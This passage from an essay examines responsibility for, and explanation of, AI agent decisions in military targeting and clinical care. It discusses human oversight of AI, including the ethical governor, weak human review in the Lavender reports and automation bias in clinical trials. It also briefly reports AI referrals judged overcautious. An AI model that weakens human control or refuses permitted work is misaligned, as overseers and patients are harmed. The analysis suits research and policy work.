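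Champagne and Tonkens also compare the commander's agreement to informed consent in medicine. But a patient who consents to surgery has normally been told the main risks. The commander freely agrees to take responsibility for whatever the robot does, but her consent is hardly informed. She cannot have been told the main risks, because the proposal is meant for robots whose actions nobody can predict.

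She can accept a role in advance, undertaking to investigate, report to her superiors and resign if things go badly. The law can penalize her if she fails in those duties. Senator Schiff's bill, with its named commander for each engagement, is easier to defend as a rule about who must answer than about who is guilty.

### Answering for harm without being at fault

In *AI and Responsibility*, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener argues that being answerable for a harm does not depend on being guilty of it. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame the driver, but he would be callous to dismiss the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, and the child's parents are entitled to ask him what happened. Kiener concludes that people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to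 guard against harms of that type, even if they took every reasonable precaution.

When an autonomous lorry hits someone, many people may fit this description, including the engineers who wrote its software, the team that tested it and the person using it. Kiener therefore thinks that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, and that the difficulty is dealing with so many responsible people. Most philosophers do not recognise this kind of responsibility. David Shoemaker denies that the lorry driver is answerable, because the accident reflects nothing about his judgement. Kiener presents his view as the best explanation of what people expect of such a driver and admits that the argument is not conclusive.

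In a later book, Kiener (2025) also defends the idea that people can take responsibility at will. This would be a normative power, an ability to change one's obligations just by communicating the intention to do so, as people do when they make a promise. A developer or physician who was not otherwise answerable for a harm could take on a duty to explain it, apologise and help prevent another, either before or after it happened. The power would be of little use to a bystander, who would have nothing to tell the victim and might seem to be shielding somebody else. Because using the power is optional, it's possible that nobody would take responsibility. A hospital could reduce that risk by making answerability for the ward agent part of somebody's job. This is less troubling than assigning blame in advance, because people can owe an explanation without having done wrong.

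This is the most promising way to ensure that somebody answers to April or the patient's family, but it does not guarantee them a good answer. Kiener points out that a person can answer for a machine without explaining it in detail, and that a short answer can be enough. The lorry driver can say that he was careful and that the accident was beyond his control. Herbert cannot honestly say anything comparable about the ranking he followed, because he does not know whether it was an accident, a reasonable judgement or discrimination. He can apologise for the outcome, but April wants to know whether she was wronged, and he cannot tell her that just by being willing to answer.

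### Informed acceptance and a signature

A person who puts her name to an agent's action may have accepted responsibility for it in any of these senses, or may only have made herself easy to identify. Informed acceptance, unlike a mere signature, requires knowledge, time, a real power to refuse, and the competence to judge.

The person taking responsibility must understand the action in the respects that matter. The nurse has to know that she is giving up protection against a clot to protect against a bleed, and what evidence there is of bleeding. The captain has to know, before she sends the robot out, that it will abandon its post for a badly wounded soldier. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed a "responsibility advisor" that would make clear to commanders the responsibility they accept when they deploy an armed robot.

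A person also needs time to apply what they know. Porter and colleagues hold that a role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available and free of conflict with the person's other duties. Reviewing holds was not achievable for the nurse and conflicted with treating her other patient, so the hospital should not treat her silence between 20:00 and 23:00 as approval. When people will have no time to check later, they have to check earlier, as the captain can at breakfast. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss pilots, whose collision-avoidance systems take over in split-second emergencies. Before flying, a pilot should check whether the system will let him do what he ought to do, or have others check it for him, and the system's designers have a duty to make that possible.

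A person must be able to refuse in practice, as well as have the option on the screen. The nurse has an override button, but few nurses will press it if the hospital disciplines anyone whose override turns out to be wrong and never questions those who leave a hold in place. Champagne and Tonkens accept that someone who signs under compulsion is not liable, and suggest that whoever compelled her should be. If a captain objects that the robot might wander off and her superior orders her to use it anyway, she has a good claim that the responsibility is her superior's.

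Competence is the easiest of the four to overlook, because an explanation can look complete to a reader who cannot assess it. The name of April's university will alarm Herbert only if he knows its history. If he does not, Baum and colleagues suggest that whoever failed to prepare him for the job may be at fault. On the ward, the nurse may be able to confirm that haemoglobin fell but not to judge whether intravenous fluids account for the fall. She would then do better to call the physician than to accept or override the hold on her own.

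A captain has accepted the risk of an unwatched crossing if she knew what her robot would do for a casualty, had time to consider what that meant for the convoy, could have sent a human scout instead, and was able to compare the two options. If she had only signed a form that morning accepting responsibility for anything the robot might do, her superior would know whom to question, but she could tell him very little.

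## Justifying the use of force to a commander

The captain could get into trouble with her superior over the unarmed robot, but probably not with a court. A commander who approves an attack must also comply with the law of armed conflict, which sets three main tests. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, states them most fully. The rule of distinction allows her to attack fighters and military objects such as weapons and depots, but not civilians, unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm she expects would be excessive in relation to the military advantage she anticipates. The rule of precautions requires her to do what is feasible to verify the target and keep civilian harm low.

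The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but the Pentagon's manual contains similar rules. *Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior* (St Amant, Brewer and Fields, 2018) summarises the manual's rules on excessive harm and feasible precautions, and remarks that they leave much to interpretation.

Courts judge a commander by the information she had or should have had. In its 2003 judgment of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's place, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected. If an agent supplies most of that information, its account partly determines whether the attack was lawful. If the agent fails to mention a family asleep next door, an attack that would have been a crime may count as an honest mistake, unless the commander should have known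 to ask.

### A recommendation to strike

Suppose a targeting agent sends a colonel a recommendation at 14:10. The agent identifies a van in a yard behind a bakery as a rocket launcher, with 88 per cent confidence, and cites three sources. Radar traced a rocket launch at 13:40 to within 60 metres of the yard. At 13:52 a drone filmed two men loading long tubes into the van. At 13:55 a phone that the agent associates with a rocket unit was in the yard. Rockets from this area have hit the colonel's camp three times today, and the agent expects another salvo within the hour. It offers three options and recommends a missile strike.

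| Option | Chance of destroying the van | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Large bomb now | 95% | 3.0 |
| Small missile now | 85% | 0.6 |
| Follow the van and strike on the open road | 60% | 0.1 |

To apply the test of distinction, the colonel needs to know what each source shows and whether the sources are independent. If the agent associates the phone with a rocket unit only because it was near earlier launches, the phone evidence partly repeats the radar evidence. The agent should also say that the tubes could be irrigation pipes, because the Protocol presumes that a person is a civilian in cases of doubt and gives no percentage at which doubt ends. An enemy could also have planted the phone. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the Pentagon in June that foreign adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to trigger incidents.

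Proportionality is harder, because the figure of 0.6 expected deaths leaves out too much. It could mean a 60 per cent chance of killing one passer-by or a 10 per cent chance of killing a family of six. It may also be correct only if the van is a launcher. If there is a 12 per cent chance that the two men are farmers loading pipes, and the missile would kill both, that adds 0.24 expected civilian deaths. The extra deaths apply to every option, so they hardly affect the choice between the missile and the road, but they do affect whether to strike at all.

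The colonel also has to know what the strike would achieve. Compared with following the van, firing now raises the chance of destroying it by 25 percentage points and raises expected civilian deaths by 0.5. If a surviving van would fire again, and its next salvo would kill more than two soldiers on average, striking now would save lives overall (0.25 × 2 = 0.5). The agent has not estimated how many the salvo would kill, so she cannot make even this rough comparison. Under the legal test, she must also weigh civilian deaths against military advantage, which have no common unit, so counting lives is not enough. And she may know something the agent does not, such as that the camp will be empty by 14:30, in which case most of the advantage of striking now disappears.

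For precautions, the agent has to report which checks it could still make. If another drone could look at the tubes in four minutes, the agent should tell the colonel before she decides. The large bomb is a poor choice on these figures, since it raises the chance of success by ten percentage points but adds 2.4 expected deaths. The Protocol also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. A recommendation to strike therefore has to state when it expires, which the ward agent's notice did not need to do. If children walk into the yard at 14:12, the account from 14:10 no longer justifies the strike.

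US Army training, as St Amant and colleagues describe it, teaches soldiers to check first whether a course of action breaks a relevant rule, and then to weigh its good and bad effects. Torturing a prisoner stays forbidden even if the information would save lives. An agent that combined rules and effects into one score would lose this distinction, because a large enough military advantage could outweigh the fact that the targets were civilians.

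### Three levels of transparency

*Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency* (Chen et al., 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory, describes a way to present this kind of information. It adapts a psychological account of how people keep track of a changing situation, in which they perceive what is there, understand what it means and project what will happen next. The agent supports each of these with a level of information. Level 1 covers its current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it worked under. Level 3 covers the outcomes it expects and how uncertain it is about them.

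For the van, level 1 is the agent's proposal to use a missile, level 2 is the radar trace, the footage and the phone, and level 3 is the table of options and the doubt about the pipes. The model has no separate level for lawfulness, so a designer could list legal limits among the constraints at level 2 or leave them out and still follow the model.

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) ran the best-known test of the model, in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Thirty people each played an operator directing a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered a second as a backup. Everyone completed three blocks of eight missions, with level 1 information in one block, levels 1 and 2 in another, and all three levels in the third. In each block, the agent's recommended plan was wrong in three of the eight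 missions because the agent had not accounted for outside information such as the commander's intent or new intelligence.

Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right on 62.5 per cent of missions. Participants used the agent's advice more accurately as transparency rose. They also trusted the agent more and found it easier to use, and their workload and response times did not increase. The result is relevant to the colonel because the agent's mistakes resemble the one in her case, where the agent reasons sensibly but does not know that the camp is about to move. However, an agent that errs three times in eight keeps people alert. The participants were also choosing plans for vehicles in a simulation, and did not have to judge whether a number of deaths was excessive.

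Later experiments have had more mixed results. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues had people guide a simulated convoy while an agent suggested changes of route. Giving the agent's reasons made people less likely to accept bad suggestions when they otherwise knew little about the area, but adding ambiguous information made them complacent again. A review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) found promising effects on performance across such experiments, generally without extra workload. The convoy result still suggests caution about level 3, where an agent reports its doubts. For example, "88 per cent" is ambiguous unless the colonel knows that the other 12 per cent is mostly the chance of pipes.

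### Making the commander give reasons

In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), Ronald Arkin describes an armed robot whose operator has to justify overriding its limits on force. The robot's "ethical governor" is software that blocks any use of force that would break constraints drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Before a mission, a "responsibility advisor" presents the obligations and constraints that apply, and the operator has to acknowledge them before the robot can use lethal force. If the operator later wants to override the governor, the advisor identifies the constraint at issue and asks for a justification, which is recorded for others to review.

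The advisor is useful partly because it requires the commander to give her reasons before the robot acts. If she has to write down why she is exceeding a limit on civilian harm, she cannot compose her reasons after seeing the result, and writing them may make her reconsider. Acknowledging her obligations beforehand does not make her guilty of whatever the robot does, but she can no longer say that nobody told her about them.

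Arkin's governor restrains force, so requiring reasons for overriding it makes firing harder. The same rule would make firing easier in a system like the colonel's, where the agent recommends force. If she had to give reasons only for rejecting its advice, approving the missile would be easier than refusing, particularly when she is tired. A better rule would require reasons for using force whether or not the agent recommends it.

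The agent that answers questions after a mission may not be the one that made the recommendation. St Amant and colleagues imagine asking a robot about a bad act and learning that it is an exact copy of the culprit, or that its software has since been updated. They use these cases to argue that robots are not moral agents and that responsibility has to trace back to people. The cases also imply that a decision record should include the software version. Otherwise an investigator could question an updated agent about the van and get a sensible answer without learning anything about the version that recommended the strike.

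### What current policy requires

American policy on autonomous weapons is based on the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. The January 2023 version, which was in force when President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also requires that "relevant personnel" be able to inspect, audit and explain the technology and data that a weapon relies on.

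The second requirement is only that relevant personnel, who could be engineers, be able to explain the technology. The weapon does not have to explain a particular attack. For the operator's screen, the directive calls for what the Army laboratory would class as level 1 information: clear feedback on the system's status and on which actions belong to the operator and which to the system.

The directive also adopts the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, one of which is traceability. This principle requires that relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology and its development, and that the methods, data sources and documentation be auditable. A weapon with excellent records of its training data could satisfy it without recording why it chose the van. Senator Schiff's bill would require a record of the decision logic in each engagement, which is much closer to what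 the colonel needs.

Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before the Pentagon develops it, and again before the Pentagon fields it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, and the directive does not cover systems that are not weapons, so software that only recommends targets could avoid the review. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software that selects targets should count as a weapon because it increasingly decides what to strike. CSIS's proposed definition would still exclude the colonel's agent, because it requires software to select and engage targets without further human intervention, and she approves each strike. But CSIS also says the directive should cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill. This broader wording is preferable because an agent can heavily influence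 a strike without carrying it out.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive. The memorandum requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but explainability is not on the list. Its statement that commanders remain accountable refers to obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, and does not mention the choice of targets. It matters most whether the revised directive keeps the 2023 wording on human judgement and explanation.

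Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon has told its AI suppliers to let the military put their models to "any lawful use". When Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon took coercive measures against the company. If lawfulness is the only limit, more depends on whether a commander has the information to apply the three legal tests.

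The International Committee of the Red Cross wants stricter rules. In 2021 it called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and on those that target human beings. It would allow others only under effective human supervision and within limits on their targets, area, duration and situations of use. People would again do most of the explaining, but the Red Cross asks them to explain a weapon's effects, which is closer to the legal test than understanding the technology is.

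Governments have not agreed to anything as specific. The Cove, an Australian Army publication, lists the competing phrases: "appropriate human oversight" in Britain, "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in NATO, and "meaningful human control" in a statement by 42 states in September 2025. None specifies what a commander must know about a target.

In November 2026 the 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva but could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban on autonomous weapons (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). According to the Guardian, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), most states wanted a binding treaty and seven led a push to negotiate one within a year, but the convention works by consensus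 and Russia objected. The parties settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not be legally binding. For now, the colonel's duties come from the existing law of armed conflict and her own country's rules.

### Does a commander need explanations?

In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), the philosopher Nathan Wood argues that the Red Cross and the Pentagon expect too much of explainable AI. He divides military systems into three groups. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI, so the demand for explainable AI doesn't apply to them. Most of the others use fairly simple AI, which people can explain without much trouble. The rest use truly opaque AI, and Wood argues that explanations of it mainly help designers and troubleshooters. A soldier in the field, who cannot rewrite a neural network, needs to know when the system works well and when it fails, and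 she learns this by training with it.

Wood also worries that explainability can do harm, because people may assume a system that explains itself is less likely to make mistakes. He does not oppose explainable AI in the military, but he thinks good teamwork between people and machines matters far more. The 2023 directive partly supports this view, since it requires the services to certify that operators have been trained, and to check that operators and commanders understand what a system can and cannot do under realistic conditions.

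His argument is convincing for a missile that homes in on a tank the colonel has chosen. She has already judged the target and only needs to know how often the missile hits something else. She can learn that better from test results than from an account of its image processing. But the agent that recommends the van as a target has done part of the judging for her. Training may teach her that it is right 88 times in 100 when it reports 88 per cent confidence, but not whether anyone is inside the bakery this afternoon or what the launcher is about to fire at.

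A commander therefore cannot judge proportionality from a score, however well she has trained with the system that produced it. Wood could accept this, because most of the information the commander lacks is about the yard and the camp rather than the agent's inner workings. The demand for "explainability" does not distinguish between these two kinds of information. An army that took Wood's advice about neural networks would still have to make its agents report their sources, alternatives and expected harm. The commander needs to know about the agent's reasoning only where it affects how much the evidence is worth, as with the phone that may repeat the radar evidence.

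### Twenty seconds

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. According to the officers, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects early in the war. The army approved its wide use after checking a sample of several hundred and finding it about 90 per cent accurate. One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. Officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence behind the system's output.

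The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal definitions. It also said that it assesses military advantage and expected civilian harm case by case. There is not enough public evidence to settle the dispute. Both descriptions could be partly true if the procedures required a careful check that officers under pressure did not carry out. A log of which files each officer opened, and for how long, would show whether officers carried out the check.

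If the officers' account is accurate, the review could have caught very little. Most people need about 20 seconds just to read a report as long as the scouting robot's 82 words, which leaves no time to check it. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the error rate were 10 per cent, about 3,700 of those people would be wrongly marked. Checking that a target is male finds a mistake only when the system has marked a woman. If one in ten of the people wrongly marked were women, a figure invented for illustration, the check would reduce the errors in every hundred names from ten to nine.

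The officers said that the system sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers and militants' relatives because their communications resembled those of militants. They said it also sometimes marked people who had been given a phone that a militant once used. If the system had cited the phone, the reviewer would at least have known what to investigate, but finding out who was using it takes much longer than 20 seconds.

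The review they described was also a poor test of proportionality. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. A fixed allowance replaces the judgement the law requires, since the advantage of killing a particular man depends on what he does and is about to do. The officers' account also contradicts the military's statement that it assesses each case individually.

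A reviewer who can see a system's sources can catch mistakes that a confidence score would not reveal. In the Associated Press investigation *As Israel uses US-made AI models in war, concerns arise about tech's role in who lives and who dies* (Biesecker, Mednick and Burke, 2025), an Israeli intelligence officer described finding a spreadsheet attached to several people's profiles. The system had treated it as incriminating, but it was a list of at least 1,000 school students taking exams, titled with the Arabic word for "finals". The officer said that nothing else in the files counted against these people, and that they might have been wrongly flagged if he had not noticed the mistake. This is one officer's account, and it does not show how many similar mistakes others missed.

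Armies are adopting such software quickly. CSIS reports that in March 2026 the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System, which supports intelligence and targeting, a formal long-term programme. In Ukraine, automatic target recognition is already routine. CSIS is less clear about full autonomy. It writes that nobody has fielded it from end to end, but also that Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems. CSIS describes in some detail what this software can do, but not what information it gives the person who approves a strike.

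That person may soon have less time. According to CSIS, a single small attack drone in Ukraine typically needs three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to engage, and only software can reduce that number. If the colonel received thirty recommendations an hour, she would have two minutes for each. In that time she could watch the footage of the tubes, but probably not also find out why the agent associates the phone with a rocket unit. The agent would help her most by putting first whichever check is more likely to change her decision.

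## Justifying treatment decisions to clinicians and patients

People may question the ward agent's decision for years, whereas the colonel has minutes to judge a strike. The nurse reads the notice at 23:00, the physician reviews the hold the next morning, and the patient wants to know why she missed a dose. If she comes to harm, a hospital committee or a court may examine the decision long after the staff have forgotten the details.

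The physician signs the drug chart, so she needs reasons that help her decide whether to restart the drug, order a scan or wait. The patient has to consent to what happens next, so she needs to know the risks of a bleed and of a clot, and what else the staff could do. The agent's haemoglobin limit is of little use to her. A court asks whether the staff acted as reasonable professionals would have, given what they knew at the time. It needs the decision record, because an account written afterwards may include things nobody knew at 20:00.

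### Explaining or validating

Physicians wanted computers to give reasons for their advice long before most physicians had consulted one. In 1981 Randy Teach and Edward Shortliffe published a survey of physicians' attitudes to computer-based consultation. The physicians considered the ability to explain advice the most important feature of such a system, and they did not think the advice had to be right every time.

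The philosopher Alex John London argues for nearly the opposite priorities in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Physicians prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not fully understand why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. They used both because the drugs worked. Theories about mechanisms have often led physicians to adopt treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. London therefore wants AI systems to be carefully tested for accuracy, and wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate.

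Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam also favour thorough testing, but for a different reason. In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), they accept that explanation methods can help describe how a system behaves in general, but deny that current methods can show that an individual decision is sound. A heat map, for example, colours the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the system. If a patch of lung is coloured, the physician still does not know whether the system responded to signs of pneumonia or to something irrelevant in the same patch. She is likely to assume that it responded to what she would have looked for.

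The usual reply is that a physician can't tell from average accuracy whether her patient is an exception. Suppose the hospital tests the ward agent on 1,000 past patients whose haemoglobin fell sharply. Some had received a lot of intravenous fluid, which can lower haemoglobin without bleeding.

| Patients | Number | Agent was right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a lot of fluid | 100 | 40 | 40% |
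| Others | 900 | 860 | 96% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

A physician who knows only the bottom row will accept the hold. If she also knows that the agent never checked the fluid chart and that her patient received two litres that afternoon, she should expect the hold to be wrong.

The hospital should test the agent separately on patients who have had fluids, as London could answer, but patients differ in more ways than any trial can allow for, and someone has to suspect that fluids matter before testing for them. Tests on old records can also hide a mistake. Caruana and colleagues (2015) describe a system that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. They were, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A system that used this pattern to decide who could safely go home would have scored well on the same hospitals' records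 and endangered people with asthma. The researchers noticed the problem because they could read the rules one of their models had learned.

Ghassemi and colleagues' objection is strongest against accounts of what happened inside the system. The physician in this example needs something simpler, a list of the system's inputs. A log can reliably show whether the agent received the fluid chart, and if it didn't, it cannot have allowed for the chart, however its network works. London's drug example is similar. Physicians could learn that aspirin was risky for patients with stomach ulcers without knowing its mechanism, but they still needed to know whether a particular patient had an ulcer.

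The hospital therefore needs validation to know how far to trust the agent with typical patients, and the physician needs an account of the agent's inputs to tell whether a particular patient is an exception. If only one is possible, validation should come first, because a list of inputs is little help to someone who doesn't know how often the agent is right.

### Whether reasons make clinicians more accurate

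In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues tested the kind of explanation that Ghassemi's team criticised. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients in respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and asked them to judge whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The clinicians saw some cases without AI, some with predictions from an ordinary AI model, and some with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps as explanations of the predictions.

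| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73% | |
| Ordinary AI | about 76% | +2.9 |
| Ordinary AI with heat maps | about 77% | +4.4 |
| Biased AI | about 62% | −11.3 |
| Biased AI with heat maps | about 64% | −9.1 |

With the heat maps, clinicians recovered only about two of the eleven lost percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The maps should have helped them notice the bias, since some highlighted parts of the image that had no bearing on the disease. This result supports Ghassemi and colleagues, and it resembles the wider evidence that explanations often fail to stop people from following bad advice. It does not count against listing inputs, because nobody in the study saw a note that the AI had relied on the patient's age, which would have given clinicians something definite to object to.

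Language models give their reasons in fluent prose instead. In *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 92 physicians to manage written cases with either their usual reference sources alone or those sources plus GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher and spent about two minutes longer on each case. The trial was not designed to test whether physicians would catch the model's mistakes.

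*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored about 73 per cent, while the group with error-free advice scored about 85 per cent. The trial was small, but training and readable reasons did not protect these physicians from the errors.

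The AI can also check the clinician. Korom and colleagues (2025) studied a language model that read clinicians' notes during almost 40,000 visits to clinics in Nairobi and warned them of possible mistakes. Clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI, which made the model, took part in the study. Clinicians who are checked this way have already formed a judgement and have a specific objection to consider, which is easier than finding the flaw in a finished recommendation. During the day, the hospital could likewise let the physician decide on the next dose and have the ward agent speak up if it disagrees.

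Today's models are much better than the ones in these trials and presumably make fewer mistakes. That helps patients, but gives physicians less practice at catching the mistakes that remain.

### What jurors think of a physician who disagrees

A physician deciding whether to override an agent may also wonder how a jury would judge her decision. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to act as jurors. Each read about a case in which an AI recommended either the standard dose of a cancer drug or an unusual one, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm.

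When the AI recommended standard care, jurors judged physicians more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, jurors did not similarly favour physicians who rejected the advice and gave standard care. Jurors therefore found following the AI more reasonable than many legal scholars had expected, even when it meant departing from normal practice.

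More recent work suggests that an AI's opinion can also count against a physician who misses something. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues told mock jurors about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. When an AI had also missed it, 50 per cent of jurors sided with the patient, compared with 73 per cent when the AI had found it. Telling jurors the AI's error rate tended to make them more lenient.

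Both experiments used short written cases, without lawyers, expert witnesses or jury deliberation. But if real jurors react the same way, the ward agent's decision record makes it legally safer for the nurse to let the hold stand. If she overrides it and the patient bleeds, the record will show that software warned her. The hospital can reduce this pressure by recording her reasons next to the agent's. A note such as "Two litres of fluid since noon, no swelling, repeat test ordered" would give a jury something to weigh against the warning. The record should also include the agent's error rate, so that jurors do not assume the agent is always right when it disagrees with a nurse.

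### The Food and Drug Administration's test

American law partly uses explanation to decide which software needs validation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but in 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January and now in force, sets out how the agency reads the exemption. Software must meet four criteria:

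1. It does not process medical images, signals or patterns, such as the output of a continuous glucose monitor.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's judgement and does not replace or direct it.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

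Software that fails any of these criteria is a device. It can still be legal to use, but the FDA may require its maker to obtain clearance or approval before selling it, which may involve satisfying the agency that it is safe and effective. A company may avoid that review if it can show professionals the basis of its software's advice.

The ward agent fails the third criterion because it withholds the dose rather than advising the nurse. If the hospital turned it into an adviser that offered the nurse a choice between giving the dose, holding it and repeating the blood test, it would have a good chance of meeting the third criterion but might well fail the fourth. The FDA excludes software for critical, time-sensitive decisions because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. A decision about a drug due in twenty minutes may count as time-sensitive, but the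 agency has not said where the line is. The law firm Covington complains of this uncertainty in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

It is also uncertain whether the agent meets the first criterion. The FDA treats a single laboratory result as ordinary information and a series of heart-enzyme readings over 24 hours as a pattern. Software that interprets a patient's daily blood chemistry can qualify for the exemption. Two haemoglobin results on the same day fall in between, and the agency acknowledges a continuum.

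When there is time for an explanation, the FDA recommends telling the professional what inputs the software uses and describing in plain language how it reaches its advice, what data its makers developed it on and how it performed in clinical studies. The output should also state what is known and unknown about the particular patient, including any missing data. The agency wants the most relevant information first, with more detail available, to avoid overloading the reader.

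The FDA's examples of programs that do not qualify for the exemption include one that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its makers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics and published its overall performance. Professionals have enough time and training to assess it. Even with good average performance, the program is still a device, because it does not adequately disclose which information it took from the patient's record, how varied the training cases were or which variables most influenced its suggestions.

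The FDA's reading is a sensible compromise between London and his critics. Under it, the basis that a professional reviews includes both evidence of validation and facts about her patient. An advisory version of the ward agent would have to disclose that the fluid chart was missing if the chart was one of its expected inputs. If its makers never included the chart, the physician could at least see that from the list of inputs.

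The exemption's weak point is that it depends on what the software is intended to enable. The FDA discusses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, and says that some developers may need to test their products with users. But it does not generally require evidence that professionals who could review the basis of a recommendation actually do so. The clinicians in Jabbour's study could look at the heat maps, yet most of the harm from the biased AI remained. The guidance also does not require developers to prove that the variables they name produced the advice.

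### Prescribing without a clinician

The FDA's fourth criterion assumes that a professional receives the advice. In Utah, an AI system made by Doctronic may soon renew prescriptions without one. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the state's terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, and the service started the following January. The service covers about 190 drugs that a licensed professional has already prescribed, including the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but may not start a new drug or change a dose.

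To renew a prescription, a patient proves her identity online and photographs her pill bottle. The system checks a national database for a more recent prescription, then asks about her condition, side effects, allergies and other drugs. If her answers fit its clinical guidelines, it approves the renewal. Otherwise it refers her to a physician. She or her pharmacist can also ask for a physician at any time.

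#### What the company records and who reviews it

Doctronic has committed to logging every decision point and making the log available for review. Each month it must report to the state how many requests the system accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed, and any complaints or harm it knows of. It must also supply a random sample of cases with the patients' details removed.

Physicians' involvement shrinks in three phases. They review renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them, and renewals for the next 1,000 patients after it does. From then on, they review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month, so most patients will have no physician overseeing their renewals unless somebody asks for one.

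The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in April that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, and asked the state to suspend the programme. State officials refused, pointing out that a physician was still approving every renewal (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). That was a good answer about the first phase, but the board was worried about later phases. The American College of Physicians also objected to letting AI approve renewals with no physician reviewing them at the time, partly because a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

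The early results are encouraging but limited. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases during the first five months, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In the rest, the physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97 per cent of cases. Reviewers thought 69 per cent of the system's referrals to a physician on clinical grounds were right and the rest were overcautious. According to undated slides from the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with one another.

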